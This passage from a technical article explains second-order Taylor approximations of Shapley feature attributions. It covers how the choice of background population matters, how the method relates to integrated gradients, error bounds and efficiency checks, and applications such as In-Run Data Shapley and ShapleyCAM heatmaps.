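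The rankings of features by overall importance improved less. A score for matching neighbouring features in two rankings, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.432 to 0.644. A looser score, for whether the same features landed in the same quarter of the ranking, rose from 0.868 to 0.924. Features in the middle of the ranking changed position the most. The experiment covered one dataset and one network, and it used a fast approximation to Shapley values, so the exact figures may differ in other settings.

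Individual explanations can vary even more. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained each prediction of a fixed trained model five times with 100 background rows. For a transformer network trained on the Give Me Some Credit lending data, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. On two much smaller datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96–97% of runs. The attributions changed very little in absolute terms on any of the datasets, so the rankings probably changed because some features had similar attributions.

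Hwang and colleagues couldn't control all the randomness in the algorithm, and they don't claim that the background causes all of the variation. On the lending data, though, their budget of 1,024 coalitions covers every coalition of the ten features, so the variation there probably comes from the background rows.

Another option is to replace the random rows with the centres of k-means clusters, which group similar rows. In the same experiments, this made the runs agree much more closely with one another, but their attributions differed from those computed with the full training data. On the lending data, they were three to eight times as far from the full-data attributions as those from random rows. One possible reason, based on the second-order formula, is that cluster centres weighted by cluster size roughly preserve the feature means but omit the spread within each cluster. This makes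 the covariances too small, so the variance term is wrong in the same way in every run.

A larger background makes sampling algorithms proportionally slower. With the second-order formula, one pass through the training data gives the means and covariances, and each explanation then takes the same time whether the background had 100 rows or a million.

### Which population to compare with

Using more background rows reduces the noise, but someone still has to choose which rows to include. Hwang and colleagues treat the background distribution as part of the quantity being estimated, and the formula supports this view because μ and Σ appear in the exact answer. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) interprets the marginal attribution as an average effect on individuals drawn at random from the population, so the result depends on who is in that population.

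*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that a neutral reference may not exist. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about tabular data, where zero, the mean and the median can all give different attributions. An all-black image can plausibly represent "no information", but an income of zero is very informative in a credit model. The mean may not resemble any actual member of the population, a problem that *Explainable AI for survival analysis* (2024) raises in proposing a median-based alternative.

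Merrick and Taly argue that the person asking for the explanation should deliberately choose the reference group. They draw on psychological research which holds that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. For example, a student who gets a B+ wants to know what separated the essay from those that got an A−, so the reference group should be the A− essays rather than all the essays.

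The test case was a loan model with five features, and the task was to explain why it rejected a high-income applicant. The applicant's predicted risk of default was 0.28, compared with an average of 0.14 for all applicants and 0.05 for those the model would accept.

| Feature | Compared with all applicants | Compared with accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
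| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Three of the features seem irrelevant to the rejection when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but they account for about a third of the gap when the applicant is compared with accepted applicants. The second-order formula doesn't apply to the loan model, because the model is an ensemble of decision trees and has no useful derivatives. The comparison group still matters for the same reason as in the formula, because changing it changes how far the applicant's values are from the group's.

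A careless choice of background can outweigh every other effect on an attribution. When Merrick and Taly explained an income prediction against a background in which all feature values were equally likely, capital gains received an attribution of −0.79, compared with −0.03 against the real data. The person had no capital gains, like more than 90% of people in the dataset, but almost every row of the artificial background had some.

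A background can also be too similar to the explained point. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) groups the training data into clusters on a chosen set of features and uses one cluster, selected for the explained point, as the background. This is sensible for asking what sets a patient apart from similar patients. But it shrinks the displacements of the matched features, and therefore their attributions, however heavily the model relies on those features. Herren and colleagues tested the extreme case, a background centred exactly on the explained point, and every feature of a linear model got zero. Curved terms still got nonzero attributions, and the squared term's −0.01 came entirely from the variance term.

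Averaging over a mixed population can also hide large attributions. For one prediction of a bike-rental model, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals out of a predicted 210. But when they compared the prediction with individual background rows, the hour had the largest attribution in more than 60% of the comparisons. The positive and negative values nearly cancelled in the average. The gradient term in the second-order formula cancels in the same way when a feature is near its mean. Merrick and Taly recommend checking the spread of the single-row attributions before trusting the average, and grouping the rows by their attributions if the spread is large. For the income prediction, one such group, with 2.1% of the rows, gave education an attribution of −0.47, whereas the average over all rows was −0.01.

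An analyst who chooses the background deliberately has a lot of freedom and could make an awkward feature look harmless by picking a background that shares its value. Sarpong and Commey want studies to report the reference and the value function alongside the attributions. For the second-order formula, that means publishing μ and Σ, so anyone with the model could recompute the attributions or use a different population.

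## Why integrated gradients give the same answer up to second order

The midpoint slope of a quadratic is also its average slope along the whole line from the mean to the explained point. Integrated gradients, a popular attribution method for neural networks, takes this kind of line average for any smooth model. The method starts from a single reference input b, such as an all-black image, moves in a straight line to the explained point x, and averages the gradient on the way. With Δ = x − b, the attribution of feature j is

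IG_j = Δ_j · ∫₀¹ ∂_j f(b + tΔ) dt

where ∂_j f is the slope of f in feature j, and t runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at x. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley introduced this average into game theory in 1974. Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan brought it to neural networks in 2017.

A Shapley attribution can also use a single reference b, with absent features taking their values from b, so that v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest). Shapley values and integrated gradients then divide the same total, f(x) − f(b), but use different paths from b to x. With two features, b and x are opposite corners of a rectangle. The Shapley calculation follows the edges, changing one feature at a time, and averages over the two possible orders, while integrated gradients follow the diagonal.

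The model f = x₁² + x₁x₂ + 2x₂ with explained point (2, 1) shows both calculations. Against the background row (0, −2), the slope in feature 1 along the line is 7t − 2, which averages 1.5. Feature 1 moves by 2, so integrated gradients give it 3. In the Shapley calculation, feature 1 adds 0 if it changes first and 6 if it changes second, which also averages 3. The two methods agree on both features for every background row:

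| Reference row | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | f(x) − f(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −2) | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| (0, 2) | 7 | −3 | 4 |
| (2, −2) | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |

The averages are the attributions that the second-order formula gave for this model.

### When the two methods agree exactly

Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that Shapley values and integrated gradients give the same attributions whenever the function is the sum of a multilinear function and an additively separable one. A multilinear function is a sum of products in which no variable has a power above 1, such as 3x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. An additively separable function is a sum of functions of one variable each, such as x₁² + sin x₂.

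Every quadratic is the sum of a separable function and a multilinear one. Its squared terms are separable, its products of two different features are multilinear, and its linear terms and constant fit either description.

Each piece of the separable part involves one feature, so both methods give that feature the whole change in the piece. For a product z₁z₂, the slope in feature 1 is z₂, which averages (b₂ + x₂)/2 along the line, so integrated gradients give feature 1 Δ₁(b₂ + x₂)/2. In the Shapley calculation, feature 1 adds Δ₁b₂ if it changes first and Δ₁x₂ if it changes second, and the average of these is the same amount.

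For longer products, Sun and Sundararajan list five conditions that only one method can meet on multilinear functions. Three of them are much like the Shapley rule's own properties: additivity, zero for unused features and equal treatment of features. The other two are new:

- If the function never decreases in a variable, raising that variable never earns it a negative attribution.
- Changing a variable's unit or zero point, as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, changes nothing.

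Integrated gradients and Shapley attributions both meet all five, so on multilinear functions they must be the same.

The paper also proves the converse, that if the methods agree for every reference and explained point, the function must be multilinear plus separable. The two-feature case can be explained geometrically. Suppose x is above b in both features, with feature 1 on the horizontal axis and feature 2 on the vertical axis. The diagonal from b to x splits the rectangle between them into two triangles. The mixed second derivative ∂₁₂f measures the local strength of the interaction. The Shapley attribution of feature 2 minus its integrated gradient is half the integral of ∂₁₂f over the lower triangle minus half its integral over the upper triangle. In a quadratic, ∂₁₂f is the constant H₁₂ and the triangles have equal areas, so the difference is zero.

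Integrated gradients can also be useful when they only approximate the Shapley values. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2023) adapts cohort Shapley, which uses only observed rows but needs exponentially many coalition values. The paper replaces the method's yes-or-no test of whether a row resembles the explained one with a smooth weighting, so that integrated gradients can be applied. The resulting value function is close to multilinear over most of its range, so integrated gradients should come close to the Shapley values with much less computation. On a physics problem with 16 features, they scored nearly as well as exact cohort Shapley. On a chemistry problem with 1,024 features, where the exact calculation is infeasible, they scored much better than random sampling.

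### Averaging over the background data

Expected gradients are integrated gradients averaged over reference inputs drawn from the background data. For the quadratic surrogate q, the algebra is short. The gradient of q at the point b + tΔ is

g − (1 − t) HΔ

because that point lies (1 − t)Δ short of x. Averaging over t replaces 1 − t with ½, so the attribution against one reference row is

IG_j = g_j Δ_j − ½ Σ_{k} H_jk Δ_j Δ_k

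This is the single-row Shapley attribution from the derivation of the formula, so averaging it over the background rows again gives all three second-order terms. For each row, the attribution is the feature's displacement times its average slope along the line. Both vary from row to row, so the average of their product is the product of their averages plus their covariance, which is the variance term, −½ (ΣH)_jj.

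Integrated gradients against the average input therefore miss the variance term. The attributions also depend on how the references are distributed. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, mention drawing references from a normal distribution centred on the explained point. For a quadratic, this makes every average displacement zero, so only the variance term remains. With independent noise of variance 1, the attributions in the example would be −1 and 0.

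### Where the agreement ends

The simplest function on which Shapley values and integrated gradients disagree is x₁²x₂. Let the reference be (0, 0) and the explained point be (1, 1), so the attributions sum to 1. Changing one feature alone leaves the output at zero, so whichever feature changes second adds the full 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of ½. Integrated gradients instead average each feature's slope along the line (t, t) from t = 0 to t = 1. The slope is 2t² in feature 1 and t² in feature 2, so the attributions are ⅔ and ⅓.

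The mixed derivative is 2x₁, so the interaction is stronger on the right of the square. This derivative integrates to ⅔ over the lower triangle and ⅓ over the upper one. Half the difference between these integrals is 1/6, which accounts for the gap between ½ and ⅓.

In the Taylor expansion around the reference, each mixed term is a constant times powers of the displacements Δ_j. Deng and colleagues and *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) show that Shapley attributions divide each mixed term equally among its features, while integrated gradients divide it in proportion to the exponents.

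| Mixed term | Shapley | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Δ₁Δ₂ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Δ₁²Δ₂ | ½, ½ | ⅔, ⅓ |
| Δ₁³Δ₂ | ½, ½ | ¾, ¼ |
| Δ₁²Δ₂² | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Δ₁Δ₂Δ₃ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| Δ₁²Δ₂Δ₃ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ½, ¼, ¼ |

The Shapley column follows because a mixed term is zero until all its features have changed from their reference values. For integrated gradients, take a term with total degree M in which feature j has exponent m_j. At position t on the line, the term's partial derivative with respect to feature j, multiplied by Δ_j, equals m_j t^(M−1) times the term's final value. The average of t^(M−1) over the line is 1/M, so feature j gets a fraction m_j/M of that final value.

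At second order, the only possible mixed term has exponents 1 and 1, for which the rules coincide. The first disagreement is at third order, and only in terms that square one feature and multiply it by another. Writing f_jjk for the derivative taken twice in feature j and once in feature k, the difference for a cubic model is

IG_j − φ_j = (1/12) Σ_{k ≠ j} Δ_j Δ_k (f_jjk Δ_j − f_jkk Δ_k)

These differences sum to zero over the features, since both methods divide the same total.

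The gap between Shapley attributions and integrated gradients can be small in practice. For example, if two features in a logistic regression add 1 and 3 to the weighted sum, raising it from 0 to 4, the probability rises by 0.482, from 0.5 to 0.982. Shapley attributions assign 0.130 of this rise to the first feature and 0.352 to the second, while integrated gradients assign 0.121 and 0.361.

### Which split is fairer

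Lundstrom and Razaviyayn argue for dividing credit in proportion to the exponents, using the extreme case Δ₁¹⁰⁰Δ₂ with both displacements equal to 2. The output is 2¹⁰¹, and the Shapley rule credits each feature with half. They call this "unsophisticated" and prefer integrated gradients, which give feature 1 a share of 100/101. The Shapley calculation evaluates the model only at the corners of the box, so its result does not reflect the output's much greater sensitivity to feature 1 between the corners.

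The logistic example also supports integrated gradients. The model depends only on the sum 1 + 3, so dividing the result in the ratio 1 to 3 seems natural, and integrated gradients do this. In cost sharing, where people pay for a jointly produced good, this proportionality is one of the conditions that single out the Aumann–Shapley method. Sun and Sundararajan report that Eric Friedman and Hervé Moulin consider the condition unnatural because it covers only some cases. That objection seems weak for logistic regression, which always depends on its inputs only through a sum.

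The best argument for the equal split is that exponents depend on how someone chose to record the data. Suppose a model multiplies the squared side length of a square plot by a price per square metre. With a reference of zero, integrated gradients give side length ⅔ of the total. If the data list the plot's area instead, the model is a plain product and area gets ½, although every prediction is the same. Shapley attributions give each feature ½ in both cases. Sun and Sundararajan cite a proof that Shapley attributions stay the same under any order-preserving change of scale. The 100th power in the extreme case also disappears if the first feature is recorded as its 100th power. The second-order formula lacks this invariance because taking the logarithm of a feature, for example, changes the Taylor expansion.

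A feature's integrated gradient can also fall when the feature rises, even if the model's output never decreases in that feature. For example, let the model be f = x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂), with f(0, 0) = 0 and a reference of (0, 0). Moving the explained point from (1, 1) to (3, 1) raises the output from 0.5 to 0.75, but feature 1's integrated gradient drops from 0.25 to 0.19. Its Shapley attribution rises from 0.25 to 0.375.

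General fairness principles do not decide between the two methods. Both meet the requirements of Deng and colleagues that a feature get all of its own effect, that interactions go only to the features involved, and that nothing be left over. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that integrated gradients are the only method that is linear, respects limits of Taylor approximations and divides by exponents, but the last condition is the rule in dispute. They doubt that a single best method exists. The equal split looks safer when units are a matter of convention, as in most tabular data, while the case for dividing by exponents is stronger when all the inputs share a meaningful scale, as pixel intensities do.

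### Making the split adjustable

Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos (2025), in *TaylorPODA*, argue that the division of an interaction should adapt to the task rather than follow a fixed rule, because nobody knows the true division inside an opaque model. Their method gives each feature its own effect in full, then divides the joint effect of every group of features with adjustable weights that sum to 1. For each prediction, it draws 16 random sets of weights and keeps the one with the lowest recovery error. It computes this error by revealing the features in order of attribution size and adding up how far the expected output is from f(x) after each one.

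The test used six tabular datasets, smooth neural networks and 100 held-out predictions per dataset. TaylorPODA had a lower average recovery error than Shapley attributions on all six, for example 0.601 against 0.874 on a breast cancer dataset and 0.154 against 0.186 on Californian house prices. However, TaylorPODA's weights were tuned to minimise this error for each prediction, while the Shapley attributions were not tuned. WeightedSHAP, an earlier method that tunes the weights of coalitions, had an even lower error on four of the six datasets, though its attributions don't add up to the required total. On a related score for the three classification datasets, TaylorPODA's advantage over Shapley attributions was at most 0.01, with overlapping confidence intervals. Tang and colleagues did not include integrated gradients, so the experiment doesn't test the exponent rule.

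A more basic problem is that the recovery error depends only on the order of the attributions. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) with reference zero, revealing either feature first leaves an error of 1, and revealing the other removes it. The total is 1 for every set of weights, so the criterion cannot distinguish an attribution of ½ to x₁ from one of ⅔.

The criterion does not help with the quadratic example either. The single effects there are 2 and 3 and the pair effect is 1, so TaylorPODA's attributions can be anything between (2, 4) and (3, 3). Feature 2 comes first in all of them, so all 16 candidates tie and the explanation depends on the random draw. Shapley attributions and integrated gradients both give (2.5, 3.5). TaylorPODA makes second-order attributions arbitrary, which the two established methods do not, and it can give different attributions to features with identical roles. Tang and colleagues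 are right that the division of higher-order terms is a convention, but a criterion based on rankings contains too little information to replace that convention.

### Comparing the methods on a real model

A fair comparison of the two methods uses the same reference rows for both. People often compare Shapley attributions computed using 100 background rows with integrated gradients computed from a reference of zero, and this mismatch can make the results differ even for a linear model.

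Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points, and the numerical error depends on which points it uses. For the row (0, −2) in the example, ten steps with the slope taken at the end of each give feature 1 an attribution of 3.7 instead of 3. A single slope at the midpoint gives the exact answer, as it does for any quadratic. An error in the integral usually makes the attributions add up to the wrong total, but errors from sampling random orders for Shapley attributions cancel in the total, so the only way to detect them is to repeat the calculation or use more orders.

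Any remaining difference comes from mixed terms of third or higher order with unequal exponents. If those terms are negligible, the choice between Shapley attributions and expected gradients makes no practical difference. However, close agreement between the methods doesn't mean the model is nearly quadratic. For f = x₁³, the two methods agree exactly, but the second-order formula is off by Δ₁³ against a single reference.

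## How accurate the approximation is

The second-order formula gives exact Shapley attributions for the quadratic surrogate q but only approximate ones for the model f. Shapley attributions are additive, so the exact attribution of feature j in f is the formula's value plus j's attribution in the remainder R = f − q. If R does not depend on j, the formula's attribution for j is therefore exact, however badly q fits f in the other features.

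### A bound on the error

Let M be the largest size that the third derivative of f reaches in any direction, measured per unit of distance. Taylor's theorem then limits the remainder at a point z to

|R(z)| ≤ (M/6) ‖z − x‖³

where ‖z − x‖ is the straight-line distance from the explained point. To value a coalition S, the marginal value function patches the features of S into a background row X. The patched row agrees with x in those features, so it is no further from x than X itself. Hence the value of any coalition is off by at most (M/6) E‖X − x‖³. Feature j's gain is the difference of two such values, which can double the error, and averaging the gains cannot increase it further. This gives

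|error of φ_j| ≤ (M/3) E‖X − x‖³

The bound depends on the cubed distances of the background rows from the explained point, not on how well q fits near x. If every row were twice as far away, the bound would be eight times as large.

The distance is large even for quite ordinary inputs. The average squared distance is the sum of the feature variances plus the squared length of δ, so

E‖X − x‖³ ≥ (tr(Σ) + ‖δ‖²)^(3/2)

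Even when the explained point is exactly at the mean, 20 features of variance 1 give at least 20^(3/2), or about 89. In a logistic regression where each of these features has a coefficient of 0.2, M is about 0.09 and the bound is at least 2.7, which is too large to be useful for a probability. The bound is better for showing what the error depends on than for estimating its size.

### A logistic curve with one feature

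Even with a single feature, the formula is accurate in some cases and inaccurate in others. One example is the logistic curve f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), with a background that is symmetric around 0 and has variance 1. By symmetry, the average prediction is 0.5, so the exact attribution is f(x) − 0.5.

| x | Exact attribution | Gradient term alone | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.197 | 0.287 |
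| 2 | 0.381 | 0.210 | 0.410 |
| 3 | 0.453 | 0.136 | 0.340 |
| 6 | 0.498 | 0.015 | 0.060 |

At x = 1, including the curvature makes the approximation less accurate. The gradient term alone is 0.034 too low, while the full formula is 0.056 too high. The variance term causes the loss of accuracy, since the other two terms together give 0.242, which is only 0.011 too high. The curve has no curvature at the background mean, and by symmetry the spread of the background does not change the average prediction. The variance term should therefore be zero, but the formula applies the curvature at x to the whole background and adds 0.045.

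Including curvature cuts the error from 0.171 to 0.029 at x = 2 and from 0.317 to 0.113 at x = 3. The variance term is still spurious at both points, but the displacement-curvature term makes up for much of the slope that the gradient term misses.

Neither version is accurate at x = 6. The curve is almost flat there, with a slope of 0.0025 and a second derivative of about the same size, so the derivatives barely reflect the rise from 0.5 to nearly 1. The quadratic fits closely nearby, within 0.001 of the curve at x = 5, but at the background mean it gives 0.939 instead of 0.5.

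This flattening of the output is called saturation. It's an awkward weakness because a logistic output is flattest where the model is most confident, and people often want confident predictions explained.

The bound holds here, but it is loose. The third derivative of the logistic curve is never larger than 1/8 in absolute value. If the background values are −1 and 1, equally often, the bound is 0.17 at x = 1, where the actual error is 0.056, and 9.75 at x = 6, where the actual error is 0.437. With only one feature, the bound can be halved because f(x), the value with the feature known, has no error.

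### Choosing the output scale

On the log-odds scale, the same model is f(x) = x. The log-odds of any logistic regression are linear in the features, so the Hessian is zero and the formula is exact, as it is for any linear model. The four attributions in the example become 1, 2, 3 and 6.

These attributions are exact, but they explain the log-odds rather than the probability. Increasing x from 3 to 6 doubles the log-odds attribution but raises the probability attribution only from 0.453 to 0.498. With several features, the two scales can also divide a prediction differently, so one set of attributions can't be converted into the other afterwards. Suppose two features add 6 and 3 to the log-odds, starting from a single reference where the probability is 0.5. The first feature gets two thirds of the total in log-odds, but the exact attributions in probability are 0.272 and 0.227, because either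 feature alone is enough to bring the probability close to 1. The second-order formula applied to the probability gives 0.004 and 0.002.

For a neural network, explaining the raw score instead of the probability removes the curvature of the final layer but leaves that of the hidden layers. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, by Huaiguang Cai, illustrates the tradeoff in image classification. ResNet-18 identified an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. A heatmap based on the gradient of that probability did not highlight the animal, but one based on the raw score did. However, in a picture of a cat and a dog, the raw-score heatmap for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog. The gradient of the probability avoids this because it depends on the differences between the target class's score and those of the other classes.

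### Choosing the expansion point

The derivatives don't have to come from the explained point. If s and K are the gradient and Hessian at the background mean μ, the attributions of that quadratic are

φ_j = s_j δ_j + ½ δ_j (Kδ)_j − ½ (ΣK)_jj

The displacement-curvature term has changed sign but the variance term has not, as when the formula was rewritten earlier with the slope at the mean.

A third option is to expand halfway between μ and x. The displacement-curvature term then disappears, leaving the slope at the midpoint times δ_j, plus the variance term with the midpoint's Hessian. For a quadratic model all three versions agree. For the logistic curve they don't:

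| x | Exact | Expansion at x | Expansion halfway | Expansion at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.287 | 0.264 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.381 | 0.410 | 0.439 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.453 | 0.340 | 0.495 | 0.750 |
| 6 | 0.498 | 0.060 | 0.292 | 1.500 |

At the mean, the logistic curve has a slope of 0.25 and no curvature, so the attribution is 0.25x. This is the most accurate of the three at x = 1, but at x = 6 it gives 1.5, which is impossible for a change in probability. The expansion at x gives too low a value there, because the curve has already flattened and the expansion misses the earlier rise. The halfway version is the most accurate at x = 3 and x = 6, though its error of 0.206 at x = 6 is far too large.

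Expanding at the mean requires only one gradient and one Hessian for all explained points. Because the quadratic is the same for every point, its attributions average exactly to zero over the population. However, the quadratic no longer matches the prediction being explained. An expansion at x always matches f(x) exactly and can be wrong only for coalitions with absent features.

### The efficiency gap as a check

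The efficiency gap is the amount by which the approximate attributions miss their correct total:

gap = Σ_{j} φ_j − ( f(x) − E[f(X)] ) = E[f(X)] − E[q(X)]

Checking the gap takes little compute. Computing the average prediction takes one model run per background row, and the result can be reused for every later explanation. After that, each check takes one addition per feature. If the gap is large, the approximation has failed, and at least one of the d attributions is off by at least the size of the gap divided by d. In the one-feature example, the gap is the entire error, so the check would catch the failure at x = 6.

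With more than one feature, errors can cancel. For example, the exact attributions for f = x₁³ − x₂³ at the point (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the only background row, are 1 and −1. At the explained point the slopes are 3 and −3 and the second derivatives are 6 and −6, so the formula gives 3 − 3 = 0 for the first feature and −3 + 3 = 0 for the second. Each attribution is off by 1, but in opposite directions, so the gap is zero.

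Rescaling the attributions closes the gap between their sum and the correct total, but it keeps their ratios the same. In the example with log-odds contributions of 6 and 3, it changes 0.004 and 0.002 to 0.333 and 0.167. These are far closer to the exact values of 0.272 and 0.227, but the first feature still gets twice as much as the second. Rescaling can also make correct attributions wrong. If a model adds a saturated feature and a linear one, the whole gap comes from the saturated feature, but rescaling changes both attributions. Anyone who rescales should at least report the original gap, because readers can't detect the error from the corrected total.

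A more thorough check compares f with q on patched rows for a random selection of coalitions. If q gave every coalition's value to within ε, no attribution would be off by more than 2ε. The check needs more model runs, and a sample can miss coalitions where q is inaccurate, but it can detect errors that cancel in the total. In the cubic example, revealing only the first feature changes the true value by 1 but does not change the surrogate's value.

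Goldwasser and Hooker used the same sum check to look for bias in their corrected estimates. They compared f(x) − E[f(X)] with the sum of their sampled attributions after correction. This does not test the accuracy of the formula alone.

### Where the distances are small: In-Run Data Shapley

The bound suggests that second-order attributions should work best when removing players changes the input only slightly. This is the case for In-Run Data Shapley, the method in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024), where the players are training examples instead of features. The method aims to measure how much each example helped or harmed a particular model during training.

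At each training step, the model's parameters move by a small amount, which is the sum of the contributions from the examples in the current batch. The value of a coalition is the change in the loss on a validation example if only the examples in the coalition had contributed. Wang and colleagues expand this loss around the parameters before the step, which corresponds to the empty coalition. Let g and H be the gradient and Hessian of the validation loss there, u_z the movement contributed by example z, and u the movement from the whole batch. The attribution for that step is

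φ_z = gᵀu_z + ½ u_zᵀHu

The curvature term has a plus sign, as in the expansion around the mean. There is no variance term because an absent example always contributes zero. An example's total attribution is the sum of its attributions over all steps.

The learning rate η sets how far the parameters move, so the error of a coalition's value is proportional to η² for a first-order expansion and η³ for a second-order one. An analyst explaining a prediction cannot control the distance between the two customers or patients being compared.

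Wang and colleagues checked the expansion on GPT-2, a small language model, by computing the true loss change for 20 random subsets of a batch. These are their typical relative errors, after removing outliers:

| Learning rate | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | under 5% | under 2% |
| 0.0001 | under 10% | under 4% |

The error should fall as the learning rate decreases, but it rises. The paper attributes this to dividing by very small loss changes, together with numerical error.

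These figures are for coalition values, and an attribution can have a larger relative error. The training runs used batches of 16, so an average example accounts for about 6% of the total. If two coalition values were off by 4% of the total in opposite directions, their difference would be off by 8%, more than the average example's entire share. The errors of similar coalitions probably mostly cancel, but the experiment doesn't measure that.

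In practice, the second-order term made little difference. Removing the training texts with negative attributions and retraining reduced the number of steps needed to reach a given test loss by about 25%, with either first-order or second-order attributions. Another test measured how highly a training text ranked as an influence on a new text about a similar topic. Its average rank among about 320,000 texts was 145.6 with first-order attributions and 141.6 with second-order ones. The second-order version roughly doubled training time, while the first-order version added almost nothing to it.

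Chen, Yang and Wu (2026), in *One Algorithm, Two Goals*, use the same kind of expansion to choose which parameters to update and which examples to train on when fine-tuning language models. They state that their scores are exact Shapley values only for the surrogate. Their practical algorithm also replaces the Hessian with a diagonal matrix built from the optimiser's running record of gradient sizes, so their good fine-tuning results are not evidence about the accuracy of the full second-order formula.

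### Shapley-based heatmaps for image classifiers

The most extensive test of a second-order expansion used directly as a feature attribution comes from class activation maps, heatmaps that show which parts of an image led a network to its classification. A late layer of the network produces coarse grids called activation maps, each responding to a different visual pattern. GradCAM, the best-known method, weights each grid by its average gradient and adds up the results.

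Cai took the idea of expanding the value function from In-Run Data Shapley and applied it to these grids. In the resulting method, ShapleyCAM, the players are the positions on the grid, and an absent position has zeros in every grid of the stack. The expansion is around the full set of activations, so the curvature term has a minus sign. If a^i_j is the activation of grid i at position j, the attribution of the position is

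φ_j = Σ_{i} a^i_j · (g − ½ Ha)^i_j

where a contains all the activations, and g and H are the derivatives of the output at a. This is the second-order formula without its variance term, because the only reference is zero, and with the entries for each position added up. Leaving out the curvature gives an existing method, HiResCAM.

Only the ShapleyCAM-H variant uses this formula unchanged. The main version, ShapleyCAM, first averages the weights over all positions, as GradCAM does. The two versions give the same result if the chosen layer comes immediately before global average pooling, where the network averages each grid into one number. All versions then set negative totals to zero and rescale the heatmap, so the displayed values no longer satisfy efficiency.

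Cai tested the methods on all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set with 12 networks, eight convolutional networks and four Swin Transformers. The main score, ADCC, combines three things:

- how much confidence the network keeps when it sees only the highlighted parts of the image
- how similar the heatmap stays when it is recomputed from those parts
- how small the highlighted area is.

At the layer before the averaging, or its equivalent in one network, ShapleyCAM scored higher than GradCAM on all 12 networks, but only by 0.05 to 0.15 points out of 100. On ResNet-50, GradCAM scored 78.64, ShapleyCAM 78.77 and random weights 48.77. Results on two other measures were mixed. The share of images for which the highlighted parts alone increased the network's confidence was higher with ShapleyCAM than with GradCAM on seven networks and lower on five. Hiding the highlighted parts reduced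 confidence more, which is better, on six networks and less on the other six.

The networks' structure makes such small differences expected. In nearly all of them, everything after this layer is an average followed by a weighted sum, so the raw class scores are linear in the activations. Cai's output adds the raw score to the logarithm of the class probability, and only the logarithm is curved. When the network is confident, even that part is nearly flat. The comparison at this layer therefore provides little evidence of how well a quadratic can represent a strongly curved model.

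The choice of output mattered much more than the curvature term. On ResNet-18, the share of images with increased confidence was 21.4% for heatmaps based on the probability, 23.7% for the raw score and about 34% for the combined output. The curvature term changed this share by only 0.15 percentage points. (The ablation table lists the combined-output result under GradCAM, but the figures match ShapleyCAM's in the main table, where GradCAM's share is 33.8%.) On ADCC, though, the raw score did slightly better than the combined output.

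An earlier layer of the Swin Transformers gives a harder test, because a good deal of nonlinear computation still follows it. Here the curvature term has a large effect on ADCC:

| Network | Random weights | First order (HiResCAM) | Second order (ShapleyCAM-H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 46.5 | 24.6 | 43.1 |
| Swin-S | 49.2 | 22.5 | 39.5 |
| Swin-B | 48.2 | 24.1 | 39.2 |
| Swin-L | 48.1 | 29.4 | 42.5 |

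The second-order heatmaps are much better than the first-order ones but still worse than random weights on every network. Cai suggests that polynomials may approximate self-attention poorly, which these networks use to combine information from different parts of an image. The reference may also contribute to the error, because setting all the activations at a position to zero can be a large change, and the error bound grows with the cube of the size of that change.

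*Not All CAMs Are Complete* identifies saturation as a persistent weakness of gradient-based activation maps and proposes a framework that uses a distribution of perturbed inputs. Integrated gradients are a special case of this framework. Evaluating the gradient at several points would also help with the logistic curve at x = 6, where any calculation that uses only the explained point misses the steep part of the curve.

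Cai's scores measure how useful a heatmap is, not how close it is to Shapley values, and Cai acknowledges that they can be misleading. A heatmap that gives equal weight to almost every pixel gets a nearly perfect result on three of the six measures without explaining anything. Cai does not compare ShapleyCAM with exact Shapley values. A 7 × 7 grid has 2⁴⁹ coalitions, so the comparison would need a coarser grid or heavy sampling.

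Goldwasser and Hooker did not make the comparison for their formula either, because they considered that exact values would take too much computation. This is fair for most of their datasets, but their simulated dataset has only ten features and therefore 1,024 coalitions. They suspect that the quadratic is a poor approximation for neural networks with steep gradients and Hessians, because the formula removed less sampling noise for those models. This evidence is indirect because noise reduction depends on correlation, so a surrogate whose attributions were always half the correct size could remove all the noise and still be badly wrong as an explanation.

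## Computing the gradient and curvature terms

The second-order formula takes a model with usable derivatives, an explained point x and the background data. The calculation has five steps:

1. Compute the background mean μ and the displacement δ = x − μ.
2. Compute the gradient g at the explained point.
3. Compute the vector Hδ without forming H.
4. Compute or estimate (ΣH)_jj for every feature j.
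5. Set φ_j = g_j δ_j − ½ δ_j (Hδ)_j − ½ (ΣH)_jj and check the efficiency gap.

For step 2, libraries such as PyTorch and JAX use automatic differentiation. They record the operations that produced the output and apply the chain rule to them in reverse. One backward pass gives the slopes in all d features and typically takes two or three times as long as running the model.

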